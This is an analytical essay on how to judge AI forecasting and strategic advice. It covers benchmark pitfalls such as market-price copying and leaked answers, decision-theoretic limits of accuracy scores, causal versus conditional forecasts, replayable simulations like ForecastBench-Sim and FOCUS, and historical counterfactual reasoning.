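On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see a recent market price, which is itself a good forecast. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with these prices, and that the model copied the price exactly in 26 of 122 cases. A system may therefore score well on these questions just by copying the price.

In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, Dominus (2026) measured what forecasters added to the market price they had seen. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than that price, and none was demonstrably more accurate once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. About 90 entries could plausibly have had no real advantage or disadvantage, and chance alone would make about two of those look better than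 the market. But others had singled out these two before Dominus ran the tests, so their results are more credible than those of two winners picked from a long list afterwards.

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so copying those prices doesn't make the comparison between people and machines unfair. It does limit what readers can infer from the scores about strategic advice, because most of the questions a president faces in secret have no market. ForecastBench ran its own basic models, which lack search tools, with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the price as the forecast would have scored 70.9.

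The fairest measure of forecasters is how much more accurate they are than the market price. On the 57 market questions with known answers, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100 (lower is better). An organisation could test an adviser similarly by recording its own staff's estimate first and crediting the adviser only for improving on it.

### Leaked answers

An AI system can seem to predict a past event when it has picked up the answer from its training data or from a web page updated later. Even a small leak matters in a test as sensitive as Bench to the Future 2. If the answers to 5% of the questions leaked to a system with a typical score of 0.13, its score would improve by about 0.0065, which is more than the smallest difference the test can detect.

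The frozen archive keeps out later web pages, and Liptay and colleagues test only models whose training data end before October 2025. They excluded a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, after a check suggested that its training data included the answers. The test therefore cannot rank the newest models, and its makers will have to keep replacing the questions.

Answers can't leak in live contests because they don't exist yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* warned in May that most claims of human-level bots relied on past events, and that nobody had reliably reproduced those results in large live tests. The spring and summer Metaculus contests were live, so leaks can't explain how close the bots came, though neither was large.

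### AI help for human forecasters

Leaders will often use AI to assist their advisers rather than replace them. In an early experiment, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. One group's assistant was instructed to follow good forecasting practice, while the control group's was a weaker model that gave no probabilities. The first group's forecasts were about a quarter more accurate than the control group's.

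A third group did about as well, although the researchers had told its assistant to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. Without one unusual question, the good assistant's advantage over the control group was a little over 40%, and the overconfident assistant's was a little under 30%. Removing one question changed the results this much because the experiment had plenty of people but only six events, and luck on each event affected everyone who forecast it. For comparison, Liptay and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which training people in forecasting, without AI, improved their accuracy by 6% to 12%.

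The models in that experiment are now far out of date, and the large contests since then have mostly had people compete against AI systems instead of working with them. When AI systems forecast worse than experts, a leader only needed to know whether they helped people. Now that the best ones are about as accurate as professionals, a leader also needs to know whether a person with AI help forecasts better than the AI system alone.

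Suppose an AI system's forecasts typically miss the true probability by 10 percentage points and an adviser's by 15, and their errors are independent. The average of the two forecasts will typically miss by

√(10² + 15²) / 2 ≈ 9.0 points

which is slightly better than the AI system alone. If the adviser's typical error is 20 points, the average misses by 11.2, so the adviser makes the forecast worse. Shared errors also remove the benefit. With an adviser whose typical error is 15 points, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of errors raises the error of the average from 9.0 to 10.9. An adviser who forms an opinion by reading the AI system's own summary of the news will probably share many of its errors.

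According to de Neufville, top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the Pros in the summer contest did this, the contest partly compared people using AI with AI alone, and the Pros' involvement added too little to detect.

Less accurate advisers can still help if they know something the AI system doesn't and the leader gives their forecasts less weight. In the example, an adviser with independent information and a typical error of 20 points lowers the combined error to 8.9 points if the leader weights the adviser's forecast at one fifth. To choose that weight, the leader needs to know how accurate the adviser and the AI system are, which takes a long record of scored forecasts from each.

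## What forecasting accuracy leaves out of a policy decision

A leader who gets more accurate forecasts from an AI system may still make the same decisions. A better forecast helps only if it leads to a different choice and answers the question that choice depends on.

### When a better forecast changes the choice

The cost-loss rule, which meteorologists use to judge when a warning justifies action, shows which improvements matter. Suppose a foreign ministry can evacuate an embassy at a cost C, and an attack on the staffed embassy would cause a loss L. Evacuating costs C whether or not an attack follows. Staying costs pL on average, where p is the probability of an attack. The ministry should therefore evacuate if

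p > C / L

If evacuating means a loss of 20 and staying through an attack means a loss of 100, the ministry should evacuate when the probability of an attack is above 20%. It would still evacuate if a new forecast raised the probability from 60% to 75%, but it would stay if a forecast lowered it from 25% to 15%. If 15% is correct, the expected loss from staying is 15 instead of the 20 from evacuating, so the new forecast reduces the expected loss by 5.

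The Brier score ranks these two improvements in the opposite order. If the new probability is correct in each case, moving from 60% to 75% improves the expected score by 0.15² = 0.0225, while moving from 25% to 15% improves it by only 0.10² = 0.01.

There is still a good reason to use the score. An error matters only to deciders whose threshold, t, lies between the forecast, f, and the true probability, p, and it costs each of them |p − t| × L. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the cost of the error is

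L × (f − p)² / 2

The Brier score measures how useful a forecaster would be to a large group of people whose probability thresholds for acting are evenly spread, but a president has only one threshold for each decision.

The probability at which prevention becomes worthwhile is low for disasters. If a disaster would cost $100 million and preventing it would cost $5 million, that threshold is 5%. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models on rare events in a city-building game, which the researchers reran 1,000 times from the same point to estimate the true probabilities. These events had a 1.5% chance on average, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Forecasting 10% when the true probability is 1.5% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.007, but it would lead someone with a 5% threshold to spend $5 million to avoid an average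 loss of $1.5 million.

The best models overall do not always make the best forecasts of dangerous events. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable language models made worse forecasts of quantities whose growth accelerates and may end suddenly, as can happen in finance and epidemics.

### When accuracy can stand in for good decisions

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem with proxies. They would like to judge a heart drug by its effect on heartbeats instead of waiting to see who dies. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for such a substitution. The treatment must affect the short-term measure, the measure must predict the long-term outcome, and the treatment must have no effect on the outcome except through the measure. In symbols, the last condition is

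P(outcome | measure, treatment) = P(outcome | measure)

Some drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, but patients who took them died more often than patients who took a placebo.

Forecasting accuracy can be a poor substitute for decision quality when measuring the effect of AI help. An AI system might greatly improve a ministry's forecasts only after the minister has already decided, leaving the decision unchanged. It might also suggest a better option without improving any forecast. Suppose a leader is choosing between plans with a 40% and a 55% chance of success. Knowing those chances exactly can't raise the leader's chance of success above 55%, but an adviser can raise it to 70% by proposing a third plan with those odds.

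AI help could improve the forecasts but harm the decision. Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable for the process as well as the forecast itself, because scenario planning makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. Leaders who only ask an AI system for a probability miss that joint thinking. He also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation.

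The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several short-term measures into a surrogate index. Researchers use older data to fit a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from these measures. They apply the formula to everyone in a new experiment and compare the predictions for the treated and untreated groups. In a job-training programme, an index based on employment over the first six quarters gave a good estimate of the effect over nine years.

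An index for strategic advice could combine forecasting accuracy, the number of serious options considered and blinded ratings of the decision file. But setting the weights would require many past decisions with known long-term results. The measures would also have to relate to results in the same way for new decisions as they did for the old ones. AI help could easily change that relationship, for example by making careless memos look careful.

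### Conditional and causal forecasts

The cost-loss rule above assumes that evacuating removes the whole loss. Most policies only change the odds, so a leader should act if

(probability of the loss without action − probability with action) × L > C

Both probabilities must be causal forecasts, meaning the chance of the event if the leader chose that option and all else were left as it was. Forecasters more often supply conditional forecasts, meaning the chance of the event in cases where the option turns out to be taken, and using these instead can reverse the advice.

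Suppose there are 100 crises, half of them severe and half mild. Intervention cuts the chance of war from 50% to 40% in severe crises and from 20% to 10% in mild ones. Leaders mostly intervene when a crisis is severe.

| | Severe crises | Mild crises | All crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders intervene | 16 wars in 40 | 1 war in 10 | 17 wars in 50 (34%) |
| Leaders abstain | 5 wars in 10 | 8 wars in 40 | 13 wars in 50 (26%) |

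In an example with 100 crises, leaders intervene in 50. Intervention lowers the risk of war by ten percentage points in every crisis, but war follows 34% of interventions and only 26% of abstentions because leaders tend to intervene in the more dangerous crises. A forecaster who gave exactly these two percentages would be perfectly calibrated. A leader who took the difference between them as the effect of intervention would stop intervening, and the number of wars would rise from 30 to 35.

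To get the causal forecast, an analyst weights the rate for each kind of crisis by how common that kind is among all crises:

- if leaders always intervened: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%
- if leaders never intervened: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%

Intervention is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than a tenth as much as a war. This calculation works because the analyst can observe severity, and nothing else affects both the leader's choice and the chance of war.

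*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives a real example of the same problem. The company asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage, with and without a US law pausing the training of the most advanced models. Claude answered 62% with the law and 8% without it. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that only a major shock could get it through and that such a shock would also make damage likely. The 62% estimate came from this reasoning, not from a conclusion that a pause would be dangerous.

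### Accurate forecasts of the wrong thing

Researchers can measure this problem in retail, because retailers set prices often and keep good records. A shop that discounts more deeply when it expects strong demand creates the same kind of misleading data as leaders who intervene in severe crises. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (Hong, Hwang and Shankar, 2026) tested whether models that forecast sales well also accurately estimate how price affects sales.

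On real sales of breakfast cereals, the most accurate model had a forecast error of 36.7%. In 16% of cases, it failed to predict that sales would fall after a 10% price rise. An econometric method designed to isolate the effect of price had a larger forecast error, 44.2%, but always predicted the fall.

Hong and colleagues then used simulated sales, for which they knew the true effect of price. When shops set prices in response to hidden demand, more data generally improved the forecasts but not the estimated effects of a price change. Adding data on an instrument (something that moves prices but has no other link to demand) cut one model's forecast error from 35.3% to 32.9% but raised its error on the effects of price changes from 9.4% to 19.3%. Anyone choosing between the two versions by forecasting accuracy would have picked the one with the instrument, even though assuming that price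 had no effect at all would have given a smaller error on those effects, 14.4%.

These were mostly models built for tables and time series, not language models that can reason about why a shop cut its prices. But the result shows that better forecasts don't always come with better knowledge of a decision's effects.

### How well AI answers conditional questions

Several AI systems have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but its standard questions are about what will happen, not what would follow if something else happened. Alexander, after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse, though Alexander gives no figures. The systems seemed not to understand the idea fully.

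An older result supports the same conclusion. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asked language models for the probability of each combination of two events, such as both happening or only one happening. Forecasters need these joint probabilities to calculate conditional ones. The best model did worse than superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.130 against 0.076. The superforecasters had forecast only the individual events, so the researchers calculated their joint probabilities by treating the events as independent. The models tested are long out of date.

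The best recent measurements come from simulations by Lee and colleagues, who can score such forecasts by replaying the same world many times. In a strategy game with five competing civilisations, each model forecast an event, then forecast it again after the researchers revealed one true fact about what happened later in the game. When the fact should have changed the forecast by more than five percentage points, models changed it in the right direction about nine times in ten. But they often changed it by too much or too little, so on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

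The models' revised forecasts typically missed the true probability by about 34 percentage points. Forecasts based only on how often similar events happened in other games would have missed by about 25 points, and no model did better. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the new fact came out, and didn't update on it, would have missed by about 12. Most of the error therefore came from forecasting the game poorly to begin with, and the experiment can't show how much worse AI systems are at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The researchers also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, so the results may understate what the models can do.

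Lee and colleagues tested causal forecasts in a simulated epidemic. They told the models that some of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21 that would cut the risk of infection at each exposure by 95%. More capable models generally gave better forecasts, and all 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that did not account for the vaccine. Without vaccination, though, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same information.

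The vaccine questions specified what the intervention does and that someone would impose it, so they tested whether a model could work out the consequences of a known effect. A president considering intervention has to infer its effect from past crises in which leaders had their own reasons to act.

Alexander's contacts at the institute thought AI systems were still worse than the best superforecasters, but they expect the systems to improve gradually at conditional questions. The institute is preparing a new benchmark.

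### Building causal forecasts from conditional ones

The same experts suggested that an AI system could build a causal forecast from many conditional ones. In the crisis example, it would forecast war separately for severe and mild crises, with and without intervention, and then weight the answers to get 25% and 35%. Real decisions involve more variables. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but easy for an AI system to work through. At least one company does something similar, according to Alexander, but there are no studies of how well it works.

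The method depends on choosing the right variables. Leaving out severity produces the misleading 34% and 26% again, and including the wrong variable can hide a real effect. For example, if intervention prevents war by persuading an army to withdraw, comparing only crises in which the army withdrew would make intervention look useless. The forecasts would also be hard to check, because 100 crises would leave more than nine in ten of the 1,024 combinations with no cases.

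FutureSearch limits causal forecasts to decisions that one person will make soon and cannot easily undo, and for which that person supplies the context. It tells its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker and to forecast the result of each option, including how other people would react.

These limits remove some of the reasons a forecaster might treat the decision as a clue about the state of the world. A single funder, for example, can make a grant without anything dramatic happening first. But leaders in the crisis example could meet all four conditions and still intervene mainly in severe crises, so the forecaster would need to know everything the leaders knew about severity. FutureSearch says its method works well for grants, but reports no test of whether the causal forecasts are accurate. It also acknowledges that the method doesn't solve the problem in its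 own example of the law, because no single person can pass it.

### Choosing the questions

A tournament scores answers to questions that someone else chose. For a leader, choosing what to ask can matter more. Suppose the foreign ministry puts the risk of an attack on its embassy at 25%, with the same 20% threshold, and can investigate one of two questions before deciding:

- Whether a militia leader has returned to the capital. If so, the risk is 30%, and if not, 22%.
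- Whether the militia has obtained explosives. There is a 30% chance that it has, which would put the risk at 60%. If it hasn't, the risk is 10%.

The answer to the first question is worth nothing, because the ministry would evacuate either way. The answer to the second has a 70% chance of showing that the ministry should stay, which would reduce the expected loss from 20 to 10, so it is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. An adviser could have an excellent Brier score on the first question and never think to ask the second.

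Questions that could settle a policy debate are often hard to score. Tetlock (2015) noted in *Edge Master Class 2015* that tournament questions have to be narrow enough to resolve, while policy debates are about large ones. He proposed using clusters of narrow questions that together bear on a large one. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with conditional trees, which link a distant outcome to nearer events that would change its probability. It compared questions by calculating their value of information.

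In late 2025 Good Judgment asked four AI systems to write forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, found serious faults in all four systems' questions. ChatGPT favoured questions about UN action, which Russia can usually veto. Claude asked about a 50% change in sanctions without defining how to measure it. Gemini assumed that exact casualty figures would be available, and Grok often wrote questions that nobody could resolve until long after the fighting ended. Adler manages a company that sells human forecasts, knew which system wrote each question, and reports no scores. The systems are also a year old. Still, Good Judgment is right that a benchmark with ready-made questions can't measure how well a system writes its own.

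### Options and values

Forecasting contests also take the options as given. Before the Abbottabad raid, Obama changed the plan by adding two helicopters with a reserve force. Nobody could have earned credit for that idea by predicting whether bin Laden was in the compound. To measure this kind of help, an organisation could record the leader's options before and after consulting an adviser, then have blinded reviewers judge whether any of the new ones were better. Counting the new options isn't enough, because an AI system can produce twenty that no government would consider.

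The cost-loss rule recommends acting when the probability of harm exceeds a threshold, and that threshold depends on values. An adviser who recommends evacuation instead of only giving the probability of an attack has therefore already chosen a threshold, perhaps without saying so.

An evaluator can estimate an AI system's threshold for recommending evacuation by varying the probability of attack stated in the file and seeing where the recommendation changes. If the system starts to recommend evacuation at 5%, it is treating an attack as 20 times as bad as evacuating. A president who considers an attack only five times as bad should be wary of the recommendation, however accurate the system's forecasts are.

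### The case for accuracy

Forecasting accuracy may still be strong evidence about an adviser's judgment. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, argue that accurate forecasting requires gathering data, causal reasoning, thinking in probabilities and combining information. These skills also help in choosing a policy. Someone who repeatedly misjudges whether governments will carry out their threats is unlikely to give good advice on sanctions.

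Better forecasting can also correct the causal error. In the crisis example, a forecaster who knows only whether the leader intervened can expect a Brier score of 0.208. One who also knows how severe the crisis is can expect 0.194, and will see that intervention lowers the risk by ten percentage points in both kinds of crisis. The forecaster with the better score gives better advice here because the missing information was available. The retail experiment shows that a better score doesn't always lead to better advice.

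Across 17 AI models, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between accuracy on ForecastBench and accuracy on the vaccination questions. The 95% interval ran from −0.14 to 0.88, so the link could be anywhere from absent to very strong.

The closest tests involving real decisions come from companies. *Management Forecast Quality and Capital Investment Decisions* (Goodman, Neamtiu and colleagues, 2014) examined whether managers who forecast their companies' earnings well also invest well. It concluded that outsiders can use the quality of a company's forecasts to infer the quality of its investment decisions. *Firm performance and macro forecast accuracy* followed more than 1,000 large Japanese companies over 25 years and found that errors in forecasting economic growth were associated with lower profits, whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

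These findings support using accuracy as evidence about a decision-maker, but good management could explain both the accurate forecasts and the company's performance. Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues found in *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* that better-managed companies forecast their own sales and the wider economy more accurately. A company that hires a better forecaster might therefore get better forecasts without making better investments. To find out, researchers would have to give more accurate forecasts to some managers at random and compare their decisions with those of the other managers.

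## Simulated worlds that can be replayed

In a computer simulation, researchers can see what would have happened if a decision-maker had chosen a rejected option. They save the state of the simulated world, change one thing, such as a government's decision to attack, and run both versions forward. Even an experiment that gave better forecasts to randomly chosen managers would not show this for any one manager.

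If the simulation involves chance, luck could favour either version in a single run, so researchers run each version many times with different random numbers and compare the averages. About 40 runs of each give an 80% chance of telling a sound option that succeeds 70% of the time from a poor one that succeeds 40% of the time. Telling 58% from 55% takes about 4,280 runs each, but in a simulation that requires only computing time. Lee and colleagues report that their city-building game simulates ten years in about 0.11 seconds on one processor core, so 4,280 runs would take about eight minutes.

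Researchers can replay a simulated world, but a human decision-maker will remember the first attempt. To measure an adviser's effect on people, researchers would have to start many people from the same saved state and give the advice to a random half. An AI decision-maker can start from the same state any number of times without remembering earlier runs, so researchers can test it both with and without the advice.

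### What FOCUS found about "what if" questions

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, used simulations to study how people learn from past decisions. Analysts who conclude that they would have avoided a failure by double-checking their assumptions are making a counterfactual claim. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* said there was little evidence that the lessons organisations draw this way are usually right. Since nobody can rerun history, the FOCUS programme had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations instead, according to IARPA.

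Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round, in which four teams competed. One of the simulations was Civilization V, a computer game about building empires, with the computer playing every side. Forecasters read a report on a 500-turn game (one report was 57 pages long) and answered questions such as whether the Incas would still have become the strongest power if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The organisers knew the answer because they had run the altered game repeatedly. In 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock explained that the forecasters could not test the changes themselves or read the game's code. This put them in a similar position to analysts studying real events.

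A team of superforecasters came first, scoring 0.6 standard deviations above a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts. A team from the research firm Raytheon BBN scored 0.37 standard deviations above the control group, and one from Charles River Analytics did about as well as the students. Some of the superforecasters' skill at predicting real events therefore carried over to simulated worlds.

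The ranking doesn't show which methods work, because the teams differed in their members as well as their methods. Raytheon BBN recruited from the general public but used intelligence and personality tests to choose participants. It then had them follow an eight-step procedure that alternated between individual and group work. Either the selection or the procedure could explain why they beat the students.

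People who knew the subject well did not always forecast it accurately. The psychologist Barbara Mellers said that epidemiologists who advised the superforecasters on a simulated pandemic also made their own predictions, which were "way off". Tetlock said that some people who knew Civilization V well also forecast it poorly. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that skilled players might have good intuitions about the best move but not about moves they would never seriously consider. If so, an adviser could reliably pick good options and still misjudge what would have happened under the rejected ones.

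In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues studied how to combine the judgments of a team. Teams of three used IMPACT, a procedure developed in the programme. Members studied the background, listed at least five causes of the outcome and made a forecast, then revised it after a discussion. Each team answered 18 questions over six days. The researchers tested ten ways of combining the forecasts against an unweighted average. The best one included each member's earlier forecasts as well as the final ones, and lowered the error score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about factual outcomes raised the error score by 0.0019. These differences are small, and the best of ten methods usually owes part of its lead to luck, so including earlier forecasts is a reasonable suggestion for teams but not an established rule.

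### Artificial societies with hidden rules

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set researchers a harder problem in its Ground Truth project. Four teams built artificial societies and kept the rules secret. The societies were a city, a region with elections, a population facing hurricanes and a state in civil conflict. Two other teams had to work out how these societies functioned. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes the experience of one of these two teams.

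Over 30 months, the research teams requested data as social scientists would, for example by designing a survey of the inhabitants. They had three kinds of task:

- Explain: draw a diagram of what causes what.
- Predict: forecast what the inhabitants would do, sometimes after a hypothetical change.
- Prescribe: choose policies to achieve a goal, such as fewer casualties.

For the last task, the builders carried out the recommended policies and measured the results. This comes close to scoring strategic advice, because the researchers had to recommend actions without knowing the rules that would determine their effects.

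Most methods failed when the team used only one, and the team did better when separate groups tried competing approaches. It also found that imperfect knowledge of a society could be enough for robust predictions. Familiar labels in the data often misled the researchers into expecting simulated people to behave like real ones. A low score in a simulation can therefore come from applying good knowledge of the real world where it doesn't hold.

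### ForecastBench-Sim

In June 2026 Lee and colleagues published the first version of ForecastBench-Sim, which tests language models on questions like those in FOCUS. It uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. Five civilisations play for 60 turns, then the researchers freeze the game and summarise it in a report. In one world, the Komi have 19 cities and two of their four rivals have collapsed. A model might have to estimate the probability that the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

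The researchers distinguish three kinds of question. Unconditional questions are about what will happen if the game simply continues. Observational questions require conditional forecasts, about games in which some other event also happens. Interventional questions require causal forecasts, about what will happen after the researchers edit the saved game. The June version included unconditional questions and a small trial of interventional ones.

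On unconditional yes-or-no questions, nine selected models had Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, where always answering 50% scores 0.250. Their average score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, the most distant questions, where they did worse than always answering 50%. They made almost no mistakes on questions whose answers were in the report, which suggests that their errors came from forecasting rather than from misreading the report.

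The researchers tried two interventions, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They compared each model's forecast before and after telling it about the change, and scored both against what happened in the altered game. All nine models improved on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The gold may have been an easy test, because the richest civilisation in the Komi's world had only 455 gold at turn 60, and it takes little insight to expect another 500 to matter.

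Models might also change their forecasts just because a question contains an "if". To test this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165, but worsened to 0.360 when the condition was the real switch to a republic. They concluded that the model was responding to the condition's content and not only its wording. However, the switch also changed what happened in the game, which could have worsened the score even if the model had ignored the condition. A score of 0.360 is also much worse than the model would have scored by always forecasting 50%. A model can improve its forecast after learning of an intervention and still badly misjudge the intervention's effect.

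Ten people also answered 24 questions about two of the worlds, as a pilot for a larger comparison. For each question, they assigned probabilities to five ranges of a quantity, such as the number of cities. Their combined forecasts had an average error of 0.154, slightly higher than the 0.152 that results from giving each range an equal chance. People can take the test, but the pilot is too small to show how they compare with the models.

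### Replacing one result with a probability

The June version settled each question with a single run of the game, so luck affected the scores as it does in real tournaments. Lee and colleagues proposed running the same saved game many times instead, and their November version runs it 1,000 times.

Suppose an event happens in 300 of 1,000 runs. Its probability is then about 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The researchers can score a forecast, f, by its distance from this estimated probability, q:

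score = (f − q)²

If an event's true probability is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% has a squared error of 0 against that probability, and one who says 40% has a squared error of 0.01. With only one run, if the event happened, the first forecaster would score 0.49 and the second 0.36, so the worse forecaster would win 30% of the time. With 1,000 runs, a single question is enough to reveal a ten-point error, which can take about 785 ordinary questions to detect. Judging a forecaster's general ability still takes many different questions.

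With this more precise method, Lee and colleagues found that none of 24 models beat a simple rule on Freeciv questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%. The rule was to give each event a probability equal to its frequency in other games. It scored 0.074 and the best model scored 0.103, where lower is better. No forecaster could have been expected to score zero, because the true probabilities depended on everything in the saved game and the models had only a written report. But the rule did not use even the report. Ezra Karger, who helped develop ForecastBench-Sim, had competed in FOCUS as a superforecaster. Before reading the report there, he calculated how often each outcome occurred in the 50 games his team could run.

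### Language models as managers

Forecasting what will happen in a game is different from deciding what to do in it. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) had 34 language models run a fictional battery company in Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. Each year for up to eight years, a model set prices, forecast sales and divided a research budget between an established battery and a new technology. The established battery provides 80% of revenue at first but later declines, while the new technology takes years of investment before it pays off. A manager who loses too much money or badly misses sales forecasts gets fired.

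The simulation might have been in the models' training data, so Allen and McDonald changed all the distinctive names and rewrote the introduction. When they asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed and consistent descriptions that matched public teaching materials. None could give useful advice when they asked about it under its new name.

Each run's score combined total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, with equal weights. OpenAI's small model o3-mini did best, and several other models from late 2024 and early 2025 also beat the average of 249 MBA students. Newer and generally more capable models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse than the students because they made high profits but invested little in the new technology. All these models are now at least about a year old, so this decline may not have lasted.

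The ranking depends on how profit, revenue and growth are weighted, and nobody told the models to value them equally. Suppose one manager scores 0.9 for profit, 0.4 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology, while another scores 0.6 on all three. With equal weights, the second wins 0.60 to 0.47. If profit counts for 70% and the others for 15% each, the first wins 0.71 to 0.60. When Allen and McDonald told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 did slightly better, but o3-mini invested too heavily in it and did much worse. The original result therefore partly reflects how each model interpreted an unstated goal.

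The simulation also has no randomness, so the same decisions always produce the same result. Its designers built it to teach managers not to neglect a new technology, so a well-timed investment pays off every time. A real manager with the same information might reasonably think the technology had only a 30% chance of succeeding. Rerunning the simulation can't show whether the investment was a good bet. To test that, its designers would have to create many versions and have the technology fail in some of them. The MBA students had an advantage too, because their course covered this dilemma.

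### What carries over to real decisions

In Tetlock's view, Civilization V resembles the real world in that many causes interact, some choices are hard to reverse, and chance plays a part. He said "the really big question" is whether methods that improve judgment in the game would also help real analysts.

Findings from simulated worlds might carry over to real ones, since some errors appear in both. In Freeciv, models forecast values that outcomes should have exceeded only 25% of the time. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded them 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues then tested models on historical American measles records and found the same error, with outcomes exceeding the equivalent values 82% of the time at 20 weeks ahead. A simulation can therefore reveal a weakness worth looking for in real forecasts, though this is only one example.

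It is less clear that model rankings in the simulation carry over to real-world forecasting. Across 30 models, scores on the June version of ForecastBench-Sim had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions. With so few models, the true figure could be between about 0.1 and 0.7. The correlation was 0.63 for questions 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 at 150 turns. In the November version, the correlation was 0.37 with ForecastBench, 0.90 with a Metaculus ranking and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, which uses prediction-market questions. More capable models tend to do better on all such tests, and once Lee and colleagues allowed for general capability, none of the three correlations was clearly different from zero.

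Simulations also leave out adversaries who adapt. Freeciv's civilisations follow fixed rules, so a strategy can win by exploiting a weakness that a human opponent would soon correct. Suppose an attack succeeds in 60% of simulated runs and waiting succeeds in 50%, but a real enemy would adapt and cut the attack's chances to 40%. More runs would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong choice. Repeating the comparison against several kinds of opponent, to see whether attacking still succeeds more often than waiting, would be safer.

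## Reconstructing what would have happened

Researchers can't replay the Cuban missile crisis or the Brexit referendum with a different choice, so they estimate what would have happened by combining records of what did happen with theories about how governments and economies behave. Historians studying a single crisis reason through the alternative step by step, while economists studying a policy with measurable effects can base their estimate on what happened in other countries.

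Anyone who calls a decision a mistake is claiming that another one would have been better, so the practical question is how to make such counterfactual claims carefully. Some historians distrust counterfactuals, and E. H. Carr dismissed them as "parlour games". Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, sums up the complaint that writers pick the turning point they like, guess what would have followed and confirm what they already believed.

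### Rules for a credible counterfactual

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed rules for this. In Levy's restatement, a good counterfactual should:

- state exactly what changes, what follows and how the one leads to the other
- change as little of the real past as possible (the "minimal rewrite" rule)
- make only assumptions that could all be true together, a requirement called cotenability
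- agree with well-established theories and statistical patterns
- use theories that also make testable predictions about other cases.

Imagining that Archduke Franz Ferdinand survived in 1914 fits the minimal-rewrite rule, because the plot to kill him very nearly failed. Imagining a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 breaks the rule, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed much else too. The economic historian Robert Fogel had a problem with cotenability when he imagined America without railways. He assumed engineers would have developed the car instead, but the technology behind the car would also have let them build railways.

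Levy adds that the chain of events should be short, since each extra step is another point where something unexpected could happen. The analyst should also ask whether history might have returned to its original course. For example, many people see the Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of US escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another such attack would soon have come along.

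Levy's last refinement, taken from Frank Harvey's work on the Iraq war, is to test a counterfactual against its rivals. Elman, Ferguson and Mueller (2017) explain in *Forum on “Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis”* that people usually compare the real world, in which President Bush went to war, with one in which President Gore kept the peace. Harvey argues that they neglect a third possibility, in which Gore also went to war. After studying Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers and the faulty intelligence, Harvey found this the most plausible alternative.

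### An air strike on Cuba

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade, and within two weeks the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to withdraw the missiles. The main option Kennedy rejected was bombing the sites, which many people believe would have led to nuclear war.

That claim is too vague to assess. It could refer to a strike on the missile sites alone or a week of bombing followed by an invasion, and the result could be one nuclear explosion in Cuba or an exchange between the superpowers. A clearer version is that if Kennedy had bombed the known sites without warning, both sides would have used nuclear weapons within a month. This version easily passes the minimal-rewrite test, because Kennedy seriously considered a strike and his military chiefs recommended one.

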